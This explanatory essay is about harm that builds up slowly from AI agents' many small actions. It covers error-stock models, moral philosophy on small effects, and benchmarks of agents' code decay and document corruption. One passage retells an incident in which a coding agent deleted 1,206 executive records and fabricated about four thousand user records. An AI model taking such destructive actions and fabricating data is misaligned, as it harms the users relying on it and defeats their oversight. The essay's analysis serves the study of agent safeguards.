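# Harms that build up slowly from AI agents' actions, with no event to mark their discovery

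## How can harm build up when no single action is harmful?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as editing files, updating records, sending messages or placing orders. It often takes thousands of actions with little human direction between them. People usually control agents with *per-action checks*, which are tests, approvals or rules that allow or block each action individually. A per-action check is one type of *safeguard*, which is any measure for reducing harm from an agent's actions, including limits on totals across many actions.

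Some harm passes every check on individual actions because each action adds too little of it to notice. For example, a software company's agent might add features to the billing code. Every change works and passes the tests, but many also leave behind something like a duplicated function or a special case that only one customer needs. A year later, a modification that used to take an afternoon takes three days. Programmers use the term *technical debt* for shortcomings in code that make later changes harder.

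An agent that tidies a sales team's customer database might occasionally shorten a job title to the wrong one or attach an old telephone number. The entries look valid, and staff only gradually stop relying on them. Small errors can also add up in an investment account. If the owner wants 60% in shares and 40% in bonds, but the agent rounds its orders slightly in favour of shares, the account could hold 68% in shares after a few hundred permitted trades.

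These three hypothetical cases are examples of *accruing harm*, which grows through many small contributions that nobody would record as events. The *stock* of harm is the amount of accumulated harm present at a given time, such as the number of wrong records in the database today. How the stock changes depends on the *inflow*, which is the amount of new harm per day, and the *repair rate*, which is the share of the stock that people or programs fix per day.

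### Accruing harm and harm that nobody noticed

Harm that builds up slowly is different from harm caused by a single event that people didn't notice at the time. Suppose an agent deletes a backup on 3 March and the staff don't find out until June, when they need it. The deletion still happened on a specific date. Or suppose an agent sends a confidential price list to the wrong customer, who throws it away and tells no one. The company never learns of the mistake, but a complete log would still contain the message and the minute the agent sent it.

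A complete log of the customer database would list every edit, and a patient auditor could mark the faulty ones, but no single edit would be the point at which a good database became a bad one. The discovery has no date either, because one salesperson starts double-checking telephone numbers in May, another starts in August, and a third never does.

The best-known failures of AI agents can be dated. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) retells the case of an investor who spent days building a product on a contacts database with a coding agent from the company Replit. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 executive records and fabricated about four thousand user records. Huang's explanation also fits harm that builds up slowly. People approve operations one at a time while the consequences add up, so a record of forty-seven approvals may give no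 hint of where the operations lead together. But the essay's other cases, a thirteen-hour outage at Amazon's cloud service and a mass deletion of emails, also have dates. These cases are evidence that people who approve operations can miss the outcome, but they are not evidence about slow accumulation, where no outage prompts anyone to look back.

A gradual build-up that no event marks can still cause a harmful event later. For example, wrong telephone numbers may accumulate harmlessly in a company's database until the company has to warn its customers about a dangerous product and cannot reach some of them.

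### The customer database in numbers

In a hypothetical example, a company holds 100,000 customer records, all correct at the start. Its agent makes 1,000 edits a day, and 0.5% of them leave a record slightly wrong in a way that no per-action check would stop. The expected inflow is therefore 1,000 × 0.005 = 5 new wrong records a day. This is an average, so the count on a given day might be two or nine, and about one day in 150 would add none.

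If nobody repairs anything, the database contains 5*t* wrong records after *t* days. After 250 days the agent has made 250,000 edits, and 1,250 records, or 1.25% of the database, are wrong.

Now suppose that customers and staff between them correct 1% of the wrong records each day. Writing N for the stock, the daily change is the inflow minus the repairs:

dN/dt = 5 − 0.01N

With N = 0 at the start, the solution is

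N(t) = 500(1 − e^(−0.01t))

Repair does little at first, since 1% of a small stock is next to nothing. At 100 wrong records it removes one a day while the agent adds five. As the stock grows, so does the number of repairs, and at 500 wrong records the repairs equal the inflow and growth stops. The stock gets halfway there, to 250, at about day 69 and stands at about 459 on day 250. In general the plateau equals the inflow divided by the repair rate. Halving the repair rate to 0.5% would thus raise it to 1,000, exactly as doubling the agent's errors would. (The equation leaves out the few cases in which a faulty edit lands on a record that is already wrong. With about 1% of records wrong, they hardly matter.)

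The inflow need not stay constant. An agent that fills in a new contact may copy the company address from a colleague's entry, and if that entry is wrong, the fault now exists twice. Code works in the same way when a new function depends on a badly designed old one. Suppose that each wrong record gives rise to 0.02 further wrong records a day, one every fifty days, on top of the original five. With the same 1% repair, the equation becomes

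dN/dt = 5 + 0.02N − 0.01N

and its solution is N(t) = 500(e^(0.01t) − 1), which has no plateau. It would stop holding only when the agent began to run short of correct records to spoil. What matters is whether faults breed faster than people repair them. If each wrong record gave rise to 0.005 others a day instead of 0.02, repair would still win, and the stock would level off at 1,000.

| Expected wrong records after | No repair | 1% repaired daily | 1% repaired daily, faults breed at 2% |
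|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 50 | 48 | 53 |
| 50 days | 250 | 197 | 324 |
| 100 days | 500 | 316 | 859 |
| 250 days | 1,250 | 459 | 5,591 |

After ten days the three versions of the database are practically the same. Chance alone moves a ten-day count by about seven records in either direction, which is more than the versions differ. By day 250 the worst count is twelve times the best. A short trial of an agent can therefore give an accurate estimate of its error rate per edit but almost no information about how many errors will build up.

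### Why a tolerance for each action does not limit the total

Someone who relies on per-action checks can defend them with an argument that looks sound at every step:

1. Each action passes its check, so its effect on the system is within tolerance.
2. An action whose effect is within tolerance leaves the system no worse than before.
3. If no step leaves the system worse than the step before it, the system is no worse at the end than at the start.
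4. So the system is no worse at the end than at the start, however many actions the agent takes.

In the database, the first premise is true by construction. The third is a principle of ordinary comparison that few people would willingly give up. The second premise is false. A tolerance is the smallest effect that a check reacts to, and an effect below that size can still be greater than zero. Each edit adds an average of 0.005 wrong records, so 250,000 edits produce the 1,250 wrong records in the first column.

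A per-action tolerance does limit total harm if someone derives it from the total that is acceptable. Suppose the company can accept 200 new wrong records over 250 days, without counting on repair. If the agent makes 250,000 edits in that time, the tolerable error rate is 0.08%, about a sixth of its actual rate. If the company then doubles the number of edits, the tolerable rate halves to 0.04%, although the individual edits are no different. So nobody can judge whether an error rate is tolerable without knowing how many actions the agent will take.

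Small errors build up more slowly when they partly cancel out. Suppose each of an agent's trades pushes an account 0.01 percentage points off its target. If the directions are random, the account is typically about 0.3 points off after 1,000 trades, because the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of trades. If every trade pushes the same way, the account is 10 points off. The investor in the earlier example is harmed because the rounding always favours shares. Wrong records don't cancel out, because one customer's wrong telephone number doesn't correct another's.

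In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) described several ways of neglecting small effects as mistakes in "moral mathematics". One is to ignore small chances that people will take very many times. Parfit's example is a nuclear engineer who disregards any risk of one in a million. If each of many components in many reactors has that chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, the reactors will soon have run the risk a million times. The database agent is a milder case of the same problem. It takes a 1 in 200 risk with each edit and makes a thousand edits a day.

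A defender of the second premise has a better reply where the harm is something people feel. They can say that an effect nobody could notice makes no difference to anyone's comfort. Parfit tested this idea by imagining a thousand wounded men lying thirsty in a desert and a thousand helpers who each have a pint of water. The helpers pour their pints into a cart, and the men share the water equally, so each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, too little to notice. If a pain cannot become less bad by an unnoticeable amount, then after a hundred helpers have poured, none of the remaining nine hundred pints relieves anyone. If "at least as bad as" also carries over from step to step, a man who drinks a full pint is as thirsty as he would be after a tenth of a pint, which is absurd.

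One of the two assumptions must be false. Parfit rejected the assumption that pains cannot change unnoticeably. A reader who keeps it must deny that the comparison carries over, and so accept that acts can together make someone much worse off even though none of them makes that person worse off at all. The tolerance argument fails either way. This matters more for code than for records, because an auditor can count wrong records, but the difficulty one clumsy function adds may be too small for any programmer to notice.

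Parfit's thought experiment about torturers addresses who is responsible for such harm. In the "Bad Old Days", a thousand torturers have one victim each, and each turns a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a perceptible difference, but by the end of the day the victim is in severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button once, which turns the switch one notch for all thousand victims. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit held that these Harmless Torturers act just as wrongly as they did before, and that a person should ask whether an act is "one of a set of acts" that together do harm.

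Companies can reorganise agents in the same way. One agent may make all 250,000 edits, or the company may start a new agent for each task and discard it after a few edits. The same records end up wrong either way, but an assessment of each agent separately would find almost nothing against any of the short-lived ones. Assessments therefore have to consider the whole set of actions together, however the work is divided among agents.

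Parfit also left open the case of a Single Torturer, who comes to work alone and imperceptibly worsens pain that has natural causes. Parfit was inclined to call this wrong but knew many people who disagreed. The dispute is about blame, so a company that only wants to know how many of its records contain errors doesn't need to settle it.

### Decisions that nobody takes as a whole

Sensible people can let small effects add up to a total that none of them wants. The economist Alfred Kahn described how this happens in markets in *The tyranny of small decisions* (1966). His example, which Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells with passages from the article, is the passenger railway to Ithaca in New York State. The train was the only reliable way into town in all weathers, but it was slow, so travellers took a car, a bus or a plane whenever they could. The line closed in May 1959 for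 lack of revenue, which dismayed the people who had stayed away from it. They had only been deciding how to make one journey at a time, and the railway alone had to decide whether to keep the line open.

Kahn argued that if a hundred consumers each choose *x*, the market makes the large decision X, equal to 100*x*, even though the same hundred people might not have voted for X if asked. This can happen even when the effect of each choice is visible. A passenger can see what one car journey costs the railway, but nobody asks passengers to decide on the total. Similarly, a supervisor who approves a thousand edits a day is never asked to approve a database with 1,250 wrong records.

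For many years, American environmental law required federal agencies to consider how a project's effects would add to those of other actions. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires agencies to consider the environmental effects of major projects before deciding on them, and in 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, an advisory body within the president's office, issued regulations for this. The regulations define cumulative impact, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Cumulative impact* (2010), as the incremental impact of an action added to the impacts of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, whoever undertakes them. The definition adds that such impacts can result from "individually minor but collectively significant actions taking place over a period of time".

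The 1978 definition is no longer in force. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) lists it as repealed after a general revision in 2020. The Council on Environmental Quality brought back three portions of the 1978 regulations in 2022, but then withdrew all its NEPA regulations, effective 11 April 2025, in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025). Its final rule under the same title (2026) confirmed the removal on 8 January 2026. The Council withdrew the regulations because the president had revoked the 1977 order that directed it to issue regulations, and it concluded that without that order it may lack the authority to bind other agencies.

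So the rescission is no evidence that minor actions fail to add up. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews* (2026), the Council later told agencies, in September 2025, that they need to consider only the "proposed action at hand", and that NEPA does not require them to analyse other projects separate in time or place. The guidance is not binding, but an agency that follows it closely goes back to judging one action at a time. Supporters of the rescission rightly pointed out in their comments to the Council that wide reviews take time and hold up projects. A company that wants to assess the total effect of its agents' actions will also have to accept extra work and delays.

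### When small costs are worth paying

The argument so far leaves out the benefits of the actions, which are why people use agents. A small harm may be acceptable if it brings a larger benefit. If every edit does more good than harm, all the edits together should too.

The idea of technical debt began as a version of this defence. In *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, Ward Cunningham (1992) described a program for managers of short-term securities, which a small team had built by gradually extending a prototype. He compared shipping first-time code to borrowing: "A little debt speeds development so long as it is paid back promptly". Repayment meant rewriting the code once the team understood the problem better. Programmers now call the work of fixing the shortcomings the *principal*, and the extra work they cause until they are fixed the *interest*.

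Cunningham defends taking on debt only if the total stays limited. Immature code "may work fine and be completely acceptable to the customer", so a check on each delivery would pass it. The danger is excess quantities that nobody rewrites, which Cunningham says can bring a whole engineering organisation to a standstill. In the database example, debt is reasonable while the repair rate is high. At a repair rate of 5% a day, the agent's five daily errors would level off at 100 wrong records. At 0.1%, they would head for 5,000. Someone also has to know that the debt exists. Cunningham's team chose to ship early and planned to rewrite, whereas a company that merely approves its agent's edits may add debt every day without having decided to.

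Philosopher Warren Quinn's thought experiment in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990) is a stronger challenge to the defence, because the person in it has a clear reason to take every step. The person agrees to wear a device that passes electric current through the body. In the 1994 reprint, the device has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the wearer cannot feel the difference between neighbouring ones. Each week the wearer may stay at the current setting or receive $10,000 to advance by one, but may never go back. Yet the high settings are so painful that the wearer would gladly give up all the money to return to 0.

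Quinn thought that most people are in the self-torturer's position in one way or another. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes some of his comparisons, including one more bite of food and one more pleasant puff of smoke. An obvious remedy is to fix a stopping point beforehand and keep to it, which limits the total. But at the stopping point, the next $10,000 will look as attractive as the last. White therefore begins *The Problem of Self-Torture* (2015) by asking when it is rational to revise earlier intentions.

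The ban on going back is important to Quinn's puzzle because it sets the repair rate to zero. Most databases and codebases can be repaired, so their owners are better off than the self-torturer, as long as they occasionally compare the present state with a much earlier one. Comparing today's state with yesterday's will not help, because the change, like the difference between neighbouring settings on the device, is too small to notice.

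Cunningham's defence and Quinn's puzzle are compatible. Small harms can be worth accepting, but judging whether they were means looking at the whole series of actions, including the benefits. That judgement also needs a *baseline*, which is what the system would have looked like without the agent or, when judging a safeguard, without the safeguard. A correct database at the start is seldom the right baseline, because records go out of date on their own. Suppose that without the agent, eight records a day would have gone out of date as customers moved house or changed jobs, and nobody would have updated them. After 250 days, 2,000 records would be wrong. If the agent keeps up with all these changes but adds its own five errors a day, 1,250 records are wrong. The agent introduced all of those errors, but the company still has 750 fewer wrong records than it would have had without it. If only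 two records a day would have gone out of date, the baseline is 500 wrong records, and the same agent has done net harm by leaving the company with 750 more.

A net account of gains and losses can mislead by leaving out some of the people affected. The company saves staff time with every automatic edit, but the customer whose invoice goes to an old address bears part of the loss. Similarly, each of Parfit's fishermen gains a little by not restricting his catch and lowers the total catch by much more, but each neighbour loses too little to complain about. A net figure means little unless it includes everyone who bears the losses and covers enough time for losses that build up to appear.

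### The vocabulary of survival analysis

Researchers who study when things go wrong often use *survival analysis*, a branch of statistics for the time until a defined *event*, such as a patient's death or a machine's failure. It is particularly useful because it can handle incomplete, or *censored*, observations. If a machine is still running when the study ends, its failure time is right-censored, meaning the analyst knows only that it is longer than the study. If an inspector found the machine working in March and broken in April, the failure time is interval-censored, meaning it lies between the two visits. The *survival curve* gives the share of cases that have not yet had the event at each point in time; a value of 0.8 at day 100 means that 80% of the machines are still running. The *hazard* is the rate at which the event occurs among the remaining cases, and the *hazard ratio* compares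 this rate between two groups. A ratio of 2 means that, at any given moment, surviving machines in one group are failing at twice the rate of those in the other. All these quantities require an event with a date, known or unknown. For the customer database, an analyst would have to choose one, such as the day the stock of wrong records first passes 400. Such a substitute event is called a *threshold crossing*, and with 1% daily repair the expected stock reaches that level on about day 161.

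## Does code decay as AI agents keep extending it?

Most coding-agent benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing AI models) start each task from a fresh copy of a program that people wrote, so agents never have to build on their own earlier code. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that requires agents to do this. It has 36 programming problems, split into a total of 196 stages called *checkpoints*, with three to eight per problem. At the first checkpoint, the agent receives a specification and an empty folder. At each later one, it receives a new specification and the code it has written so far, but not the conversation in which it wrote that code.

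In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. At first the tool only has to find text in Python files. Later checkpoints add support for JavaScript and C++, then search by code structure, automatic fixes and three more languages. An agent that builds its first version tightly around Python will have to rewrite much of it. The specifications describe only what the program should do when run, so the agent chooses the internal structure. The agent can't see the tests, because they could reveal the intended structure.

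### Two measures of decay

Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decay separately from whether the code worked. *Structural erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that lies in functions that are already complicated. It builds on cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent paths through a function and is roughly one plus the number of points where the code branches. Each function *f* has a "mass" that combines its complexity with its number of source lines (SLOC):

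mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

Erosion = (total mass of functions with CC above 10) / (total mass of all functions)

The square root stops long but simple functions from dominating the result. In a hypothetical billing program with three functions, an agent adds rules for four special customers and writes them all into the function that charges customers.

| Function | CC, lines and mass before | CC, lines and mass after |
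|---|---|---|
| Load customers | 4, 16, 16 | 4, 16, 16 |
| Print invoice | 6, 25, 30 | 6, 25, 30 |
| Charge customer | 9, 36, 54 | 13, 49, 91 |
| Total mass | 100 | 137 |
| Erosion | 0 | 91/137 = 0.66 |

If the agent had put the four rules into a new function with a CC of 5, erosion would have stayed at 0. The measure also has a weakness, because if the charging function had a CC of exactly 10, one more branch would have raised erosion from 0 to about 0.6. Such jumps matter less in a program with hundreds of functions, but the benchmark's programs start small.

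*Verbosity* is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

Verbosity = (lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code) / (all lines)

The researchers wrote 137 rules to detect wasteful patterns. Verbosity is the share of a program's lines that break at least one rule or are duplicated, counting each line once. If a 200-line program has 30 wasteful lines and 40 duplicated ones, and 10 lines are both, its verbosity is 60/200, or 0.30.

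### What happened to the agents' code

Orlanski and colleagues ran 15 models through the problems. A trajectory is one model's path through one problem. Erosion rose in 77% of trajectories and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a cyclomatic complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7.

In one trajectory, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a command-line program for managing computing resources. Its main function grew from 38 lines and a CC of 13 at the first checkpoint to 240 lines and a CC of 92 at the eighth. The program first used a standard library to read the user's options, but by the end the agent had replaced it with its own code, in which each of seven options had a nearly identical pair of branches. The function's complexity grew at every checkpoint, so the increase can't be attributed to any single one.

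Verbosity rose mainly through copying. The share of duplicated code grew by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns grew by only 0.3%.

The agents also struggled to write correct programs. A checkpoint counts as strictly solved only if the code passes all its tests and all the tests from earlier checkpoints, so one early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. The best model in the paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, strictly solved 14.8% of checkpoints, and no model solved a whole problem. On the core tests, which cover only what the specification spells out, Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 67.3%.

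Newer models have barely changed these results. On the *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, an AI data company that helped fund the research, GPT-6 Astra has a strict solve rate of 16.33% (32 checkpoints). GPT-5.6 Sol has 14.29% (28 checkpoints), the same number of checkpoints as GPT-5.5 on an earlier version of the leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Sol's code was also more eroded than GPT-5.5's, at 0.658 against 0.494, although it ran at a higher effort setting. The erosion comparison is shaky because GPT-5.6 Sol's entry lists wasteful lines at 89% of the code but verbosity at only 38%, and under the published definition verbosity can't be lower than the share of wasteful lines.

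### Why passing tests hide the decay

Tests check a program's output, so two programs with the same output get the same result, even if one has a main function of 40 lines and the other has one of 240. In SlopCodeBench, the pass rate on the broad functionality tests fell only from 62.7% to 57.7% while the number of complex functions grew more than sixfold. The core pass rate fell much further, from 64.6% to 35.5%, so some tests did show that the agents were doing worse. But a failed test doesn't show whether the wrong output came from tangled code or a harder specification.

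For another benchmark, Senior SWE-Bench, Snorkel AI (2026) reports a "basic" solve rate, which counts only tests of behaviour, and a "tasteful" one, which also takes into account bloat and how well the code fits the project's practices. Claude Opus 5's basic solve rate was 62.1%. Its tasteful solve rate, which Snorkel AI lists with other benchmarks on its *SlopCode Bench* page, was 34.7%. If both figures come from the same trials, more than four in ten of the solutions that passed the tests failed on quality.

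### Comparison with human projects

Code written by people decays too, so Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 Python projects. They sampled up to 30 *commits* (saved sets of changes) from each project's history, 13,667 in all.

| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Growth in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
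| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Share of histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Share of histories in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |

Agent code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as human code. Per step, its erosion grew about five times as fast and its verbosity about seven times as fast. Most human projects also became more verbose, so agent and human code differed less in the direction of change than in its speed.

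The comparison of levels is more trustworthy than the comparison of growth. Human projects with fewer than 100 stars on GitHub (a rough sign of popularity) had an average erosion of 0.33, almost the same as the rest, so being famous and well maintained doesn't seem to explain why the human projects look good. The growth comparison is weaker because an agent's step adds a whole feature to a small program, while a human step runs from one sampled commit to the next and may include months of work on a large program or a few corrected lines. Measuring growth per new feature might give a ratio well above or below five.

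The agents also worked under different conditions from human maintainers, who review each other's changes and sometimes set aside time to clean up. The standard prompt in SlopCodeBench contains an instruction to implement the specification, followed by "That is all you need to do." Nobody reviews the code or asks for repairs between checkpoints. The results therefore describe unsupervised agents told only to make the program work, which is a common way to use agents but not the only one.

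The benchmark has other limits. The researchers wrote the problems themselves, tested only Python solutions and stopped after at most eight checkpoints. They wrote new problems because the history of an existing project already contains people's design decisions, and models may have seen it in training. A second author also reviewed each problem. The short length is harder to defend. Erosion can't exceed 1, and at the average level and growth rate it would reach that limit after about 12 more checkpoints. Growth must slow down before then, but the benchmark is too short to show where.

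### Better prompts lower the level, not the slope

Agents may write poor code because nobody asks them for good code. Orlanski and colleagues tested this with two other prompts. The "anti-slop" prompt lists habits to avoid, such as oversized functions, heavy nesting and variables used only once. The "plan-first" prompt tells the agent to plan, write a simple solution, check it and then improve its structure. The table gives averages over all checkpoints for the standard and anti-slop prompts.

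| Model and prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Strictly solved | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, standard | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% | $0.66 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, anti-slop | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% | $0.73 |
| GPT-5.4, standard | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% | $0.72 |
| GPT-5.4, anti-slop | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% | $0.90 |
| GPT-5.5, standard | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.5, anti-slop | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% | $1.68 |

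The anti-slop prompt cut average erosion by between a third and more than half, and the plan-first prompt had a smaller effect. With either prompt, the code started out better but generally kept decaying at about the same rate. The exception was GPT-5.4's code with the anti-slop prompt, which improved between the first checkpoint and the last. In the customer database, most of these results would be like starting with fewer wrong records while the agent kept adding five a day.

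Starting with cleaner code still helps. If GPT-5.5's code decayed at the average rate for agents, the anti-slop version would take about eight checkpoints to become as verbose as the standard version had been, and about eleven to become as eroded. But runs with the anti-slop prompt cost slightly more, and two of the three models solved fewer checkpoints with it. Part of the gain may also come from overlap between the prompt and the measures, since an agent told to avoid single-use variables and oversized functions will score better on measures that penalise them, whether or not its code is easier to change.

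### Does decayed code make later changes harder?

Erosion and verbosity matter mainly if they make later work more expensive or cause more defects. In SlopCodeBench, the average cost per checkpoint grew 2.2 times from the first checkpoint to the last, but erosion and verbosity may not be the cause, because the programs also grew and later specifications may have been harder. A better test is whether the state of the code at one checkpoint predicts the pass rate and cost at the next. Orlanski and colleagues calculated these correlations, which would be 0 for no linear relationship and 1 or −1 for a perfect one.

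| Measure of the code | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.018 | 0.167 |
| Share of duplicated lines | −0.042 | 0.114 |
| Density of wasteful patterns | −0.052 | 0.151 |
| Highest CC of any function | −0.117 | 0.356 |
| Lines of code | −0.212 | 0.502 |

Erosion is almost no help in predicting whether the next checkpoint will pass its tests, and it accounts for only about 3% of the variation in cost, compared with about 25% for the number of lines. Other cut-offs for what counts as a complex function, and other ways of weighting size, gave similar results. Copying could still raise costs by making programs longer, but programs also get longer because they do more. An early description on the project's website, *slop code bench*, said that progress was "constrained when structural erosion accumulates". The correlations give that claim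 little support. The same page says that "slop" implies no judgement of overall code quality, and it is sensible to read the two measures that way too.

Weak correlations within short problems don't prove that the decay is harmless. The harm might appear only after dozens of changes, or it might affect human programmers, who can't reread a 240-line function as quickly as a model can.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tested the effect on later work more directly. They took 1,377 tasks from existing benchmarks, removed the bodies of the relevant functions and had an agent rewrite them. They kept only cases where the agent's version passed the same tests as the human original. The same agent model then tried to solve a further task, once starting from the human code and once from the agent code, so any systematic difference must come from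 the starting code.

Agents did worse when building on agent code than on human code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, better in three and equally well in one. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for the Chinese model GLM 4.7. In 454 cases only one of the two attempts succeeded, and 64.3% of those successes built on human code. The average loss was about 4 points for bug fixes and 8 for refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does).

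Small differences between the first agent's code and the human code in how they handled bad input and errors predicted these failures, but the complexity and length of the agent's code did not. For example, a human's function might stop with an error when a value is missing, while the agent's version continues with an empty value and reports no error. When there was such a difference, the odds that only the attempt on human code would succeed were 1.83 times as high. Patel and colleagues also had a language model examine the failures that followed such differences. The second agent had left the difference unchanged in 85.9% of these failures and rewritten the function in only 6.9%. This suggests that agents rarely repair such differences, although a sample of failures will contain few successful repairs. The model traced the failed test back to the difference in only about a fifth of the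 cases.

The word "worse" needs a caveat, because programmers wrote the further tasks and their tests for projects that contained the human code. An agent's function may behave reasonably but still fail those tests by behaving differently from the human code. This is still a real problem for the owner of an existing project, because the rest of the project relies on the same behavior.

### Longer sequences in real projects

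*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released as EvoClaw, compared the two ways of working over longer stretches. It used 98 development goals, or *milestones*, reconstructed from the histories of seven open-source projects. In one condition, agents started each milestone from the project's original code. In the other, they built on their own earlier code. The score combines how many of the required functions the agent added with how well it avoided breaking existing ones.

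Agents scored above 80% when they started from the original code, but when they built on their own code, the best score was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. The milestones were the same in both conditions, so their difficulty can't explain the gap. Long sessions might explain some of it, because the agents' software had to compress their working history. However, the agents kept adding new functions at a nearly steady rate. A growing number of *regressions*, failures in functions that used to work, limited their scores.

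Deng and colleagues describe a snowball effect in which errors accumulate faster than agents fix them, as in the version of the customer database where faults cause more faults. The extra effort came late in a sequence, when agents needed considerably more turns per milestone than when they started from the original code. In the middle they needed fewer, because they already knew the project. In a trial that stopped halfway, continuous work would have seemed to take less effort.

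Unlike the decay in SlopCodeBench, each regression has a milestone at which a test first failed. A team that ran its tests after every change could see the regression at once. *SWE-Milestone* is therefore strong evidence that unrepaired faults make later work harder, but weak evidence about untidy code that still works.

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also found regressions. Its 100 tasks each cover a stretch of a real project's history, 233 days on average. In each of up to 20 rounds, one agent writes up to five requirements and a second carries them out. Most of the 20 models avoided regressions in fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two, both Claude Opus models, did so in more than half. Regressions became more frequent with further rounds for 12 of the 20 models, which is only a slight sign that things got worse over time. The set-up made regressions more likely, because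 the instructions forbade both agents to run the tests.

Chen and colleagues also compared the agents' successful solutions with the human versions. For 15 of the 20 models, the agents' code followed surface conventions such as line length and naming better than people's did, but all 20 scored worse than people on the Maintainability Index, which combines several measures, including complexity. The agents' changes were also shorter than the human ones, which seems at odds with the finding that agents write verbose code. However, what agents write depends a good deal on what people ask for, and the tasks differed. In *SWE-CI*, agents were instructed to make only necessary changes to an existing project, whereas in SlopCodeBench they built a whole program themselves. Results also depend on the model. Within each company, newer models always scored higher on *SWE-CI*, with larger gains among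 those released in 2026.

### When people have to maintain the code

In all of these experiments, the programmer who works with an agent's code is another agent. Patel and colleagues left out human programmers because they would have had to recruit many, and because some would have known the projects better than others. Tangled code may therefore hinder people more than it hinders agents. People might also notice and repair it sooner.

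Data from working projects could help settle this. Patel and colleagues cite several large studies of GitHub that report more duplication and more rewriting of recent code as AI assistants spread. But teams that adopt AI assistants may also be growing faster or working to tighter deadlines, either of which could lead to more copying. Studies that follow the same projects before and after adoption, as one study of the AI code editor Cursor did, can better separate the effect of the assistants from these other causes.

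## Do documents and records decay gradually or in a few unnoticed steps?

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures whether content is still present and correct after an agent edits a document or set of records many times. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 types of document, from accounting ledgers and recipes to crystallography files and sheet music. Each of the 310 test cases has a real document of about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (word fragments), five to ten editing tasks, and some related files that the tasks don't need.

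### How a round trip measures damage

Checking a model's edits for damage normally requires a correct answer for every edit. Laban and colleagues avoided this by pairing each instruction with one that reverses it. For example, the model splits a charity's ledger into a separate file for each category of expense. Then, in a new session without access to the original, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. If an edit would lose information, such as the order of the sections, the instruction requires the model to save that information in an extra file. A perfect model would therefore reproduce the original exactly, so any difference in content is damage.

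A perfect round trip returns the original document, so the researchers could chain ten of them together, for a total of 20 interactions. After each round trip, a program written for that type of document scored the result against the original, with 100% for a perfect match. For recipes, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot.

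The method can't show whether the damage happened during the original edit or during its reversal. The scores may also overstate how well models do, because a model that carries out only part of an instruction has less to reverse. A language model acting as judge found that this happened in about 17% of the steps it checked. The benchmark leaves out edits with no exact reverse, such as improving the style of a letter.

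### Losses over 20 interactions

The table gives the average scores of six of the 19 models.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

The three best models lost about 25% of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was about 50%. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score after one round trip but finished 16 points apart, so a short trial would have missed the difference between them.

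Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 interactions with four GPT models. GPT 5.4's score fell from 72.9% after 20 interactions to 58.7% after 100. The losses slowed but didn't stop, and they may have slowed partly because the tasks repeated. In a separate experiment, GPT 5.4 kept 87.1% of the content when it repeated one round trip ten times, but only 66.9% when the tasks varied.

Four models finished about 6 points lower on average with basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code than without them, and GPT 5.4 finished 3 points lower. The models often wrote out files themselves instead of using code to make a targeted change. Longer documents also degraded more. In a test on five types of document, GPT 5.4 kept 91.4% of 1,000-token documents but only 59.9% of 10,000-token ones.

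Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking, and cautions that the simple tool set-up doesn't represent the systems companies use in production. None of the models tested is newer than March 2026, and newer ones may lose much less, since GPT 5.4 scored almost five times as high as the version of GPT 4o in the test, which came out 16 months earlier. The way the losses happened is therefore more informative than their size, which is a poor guide to current products.

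### Most of the damage came in large steps

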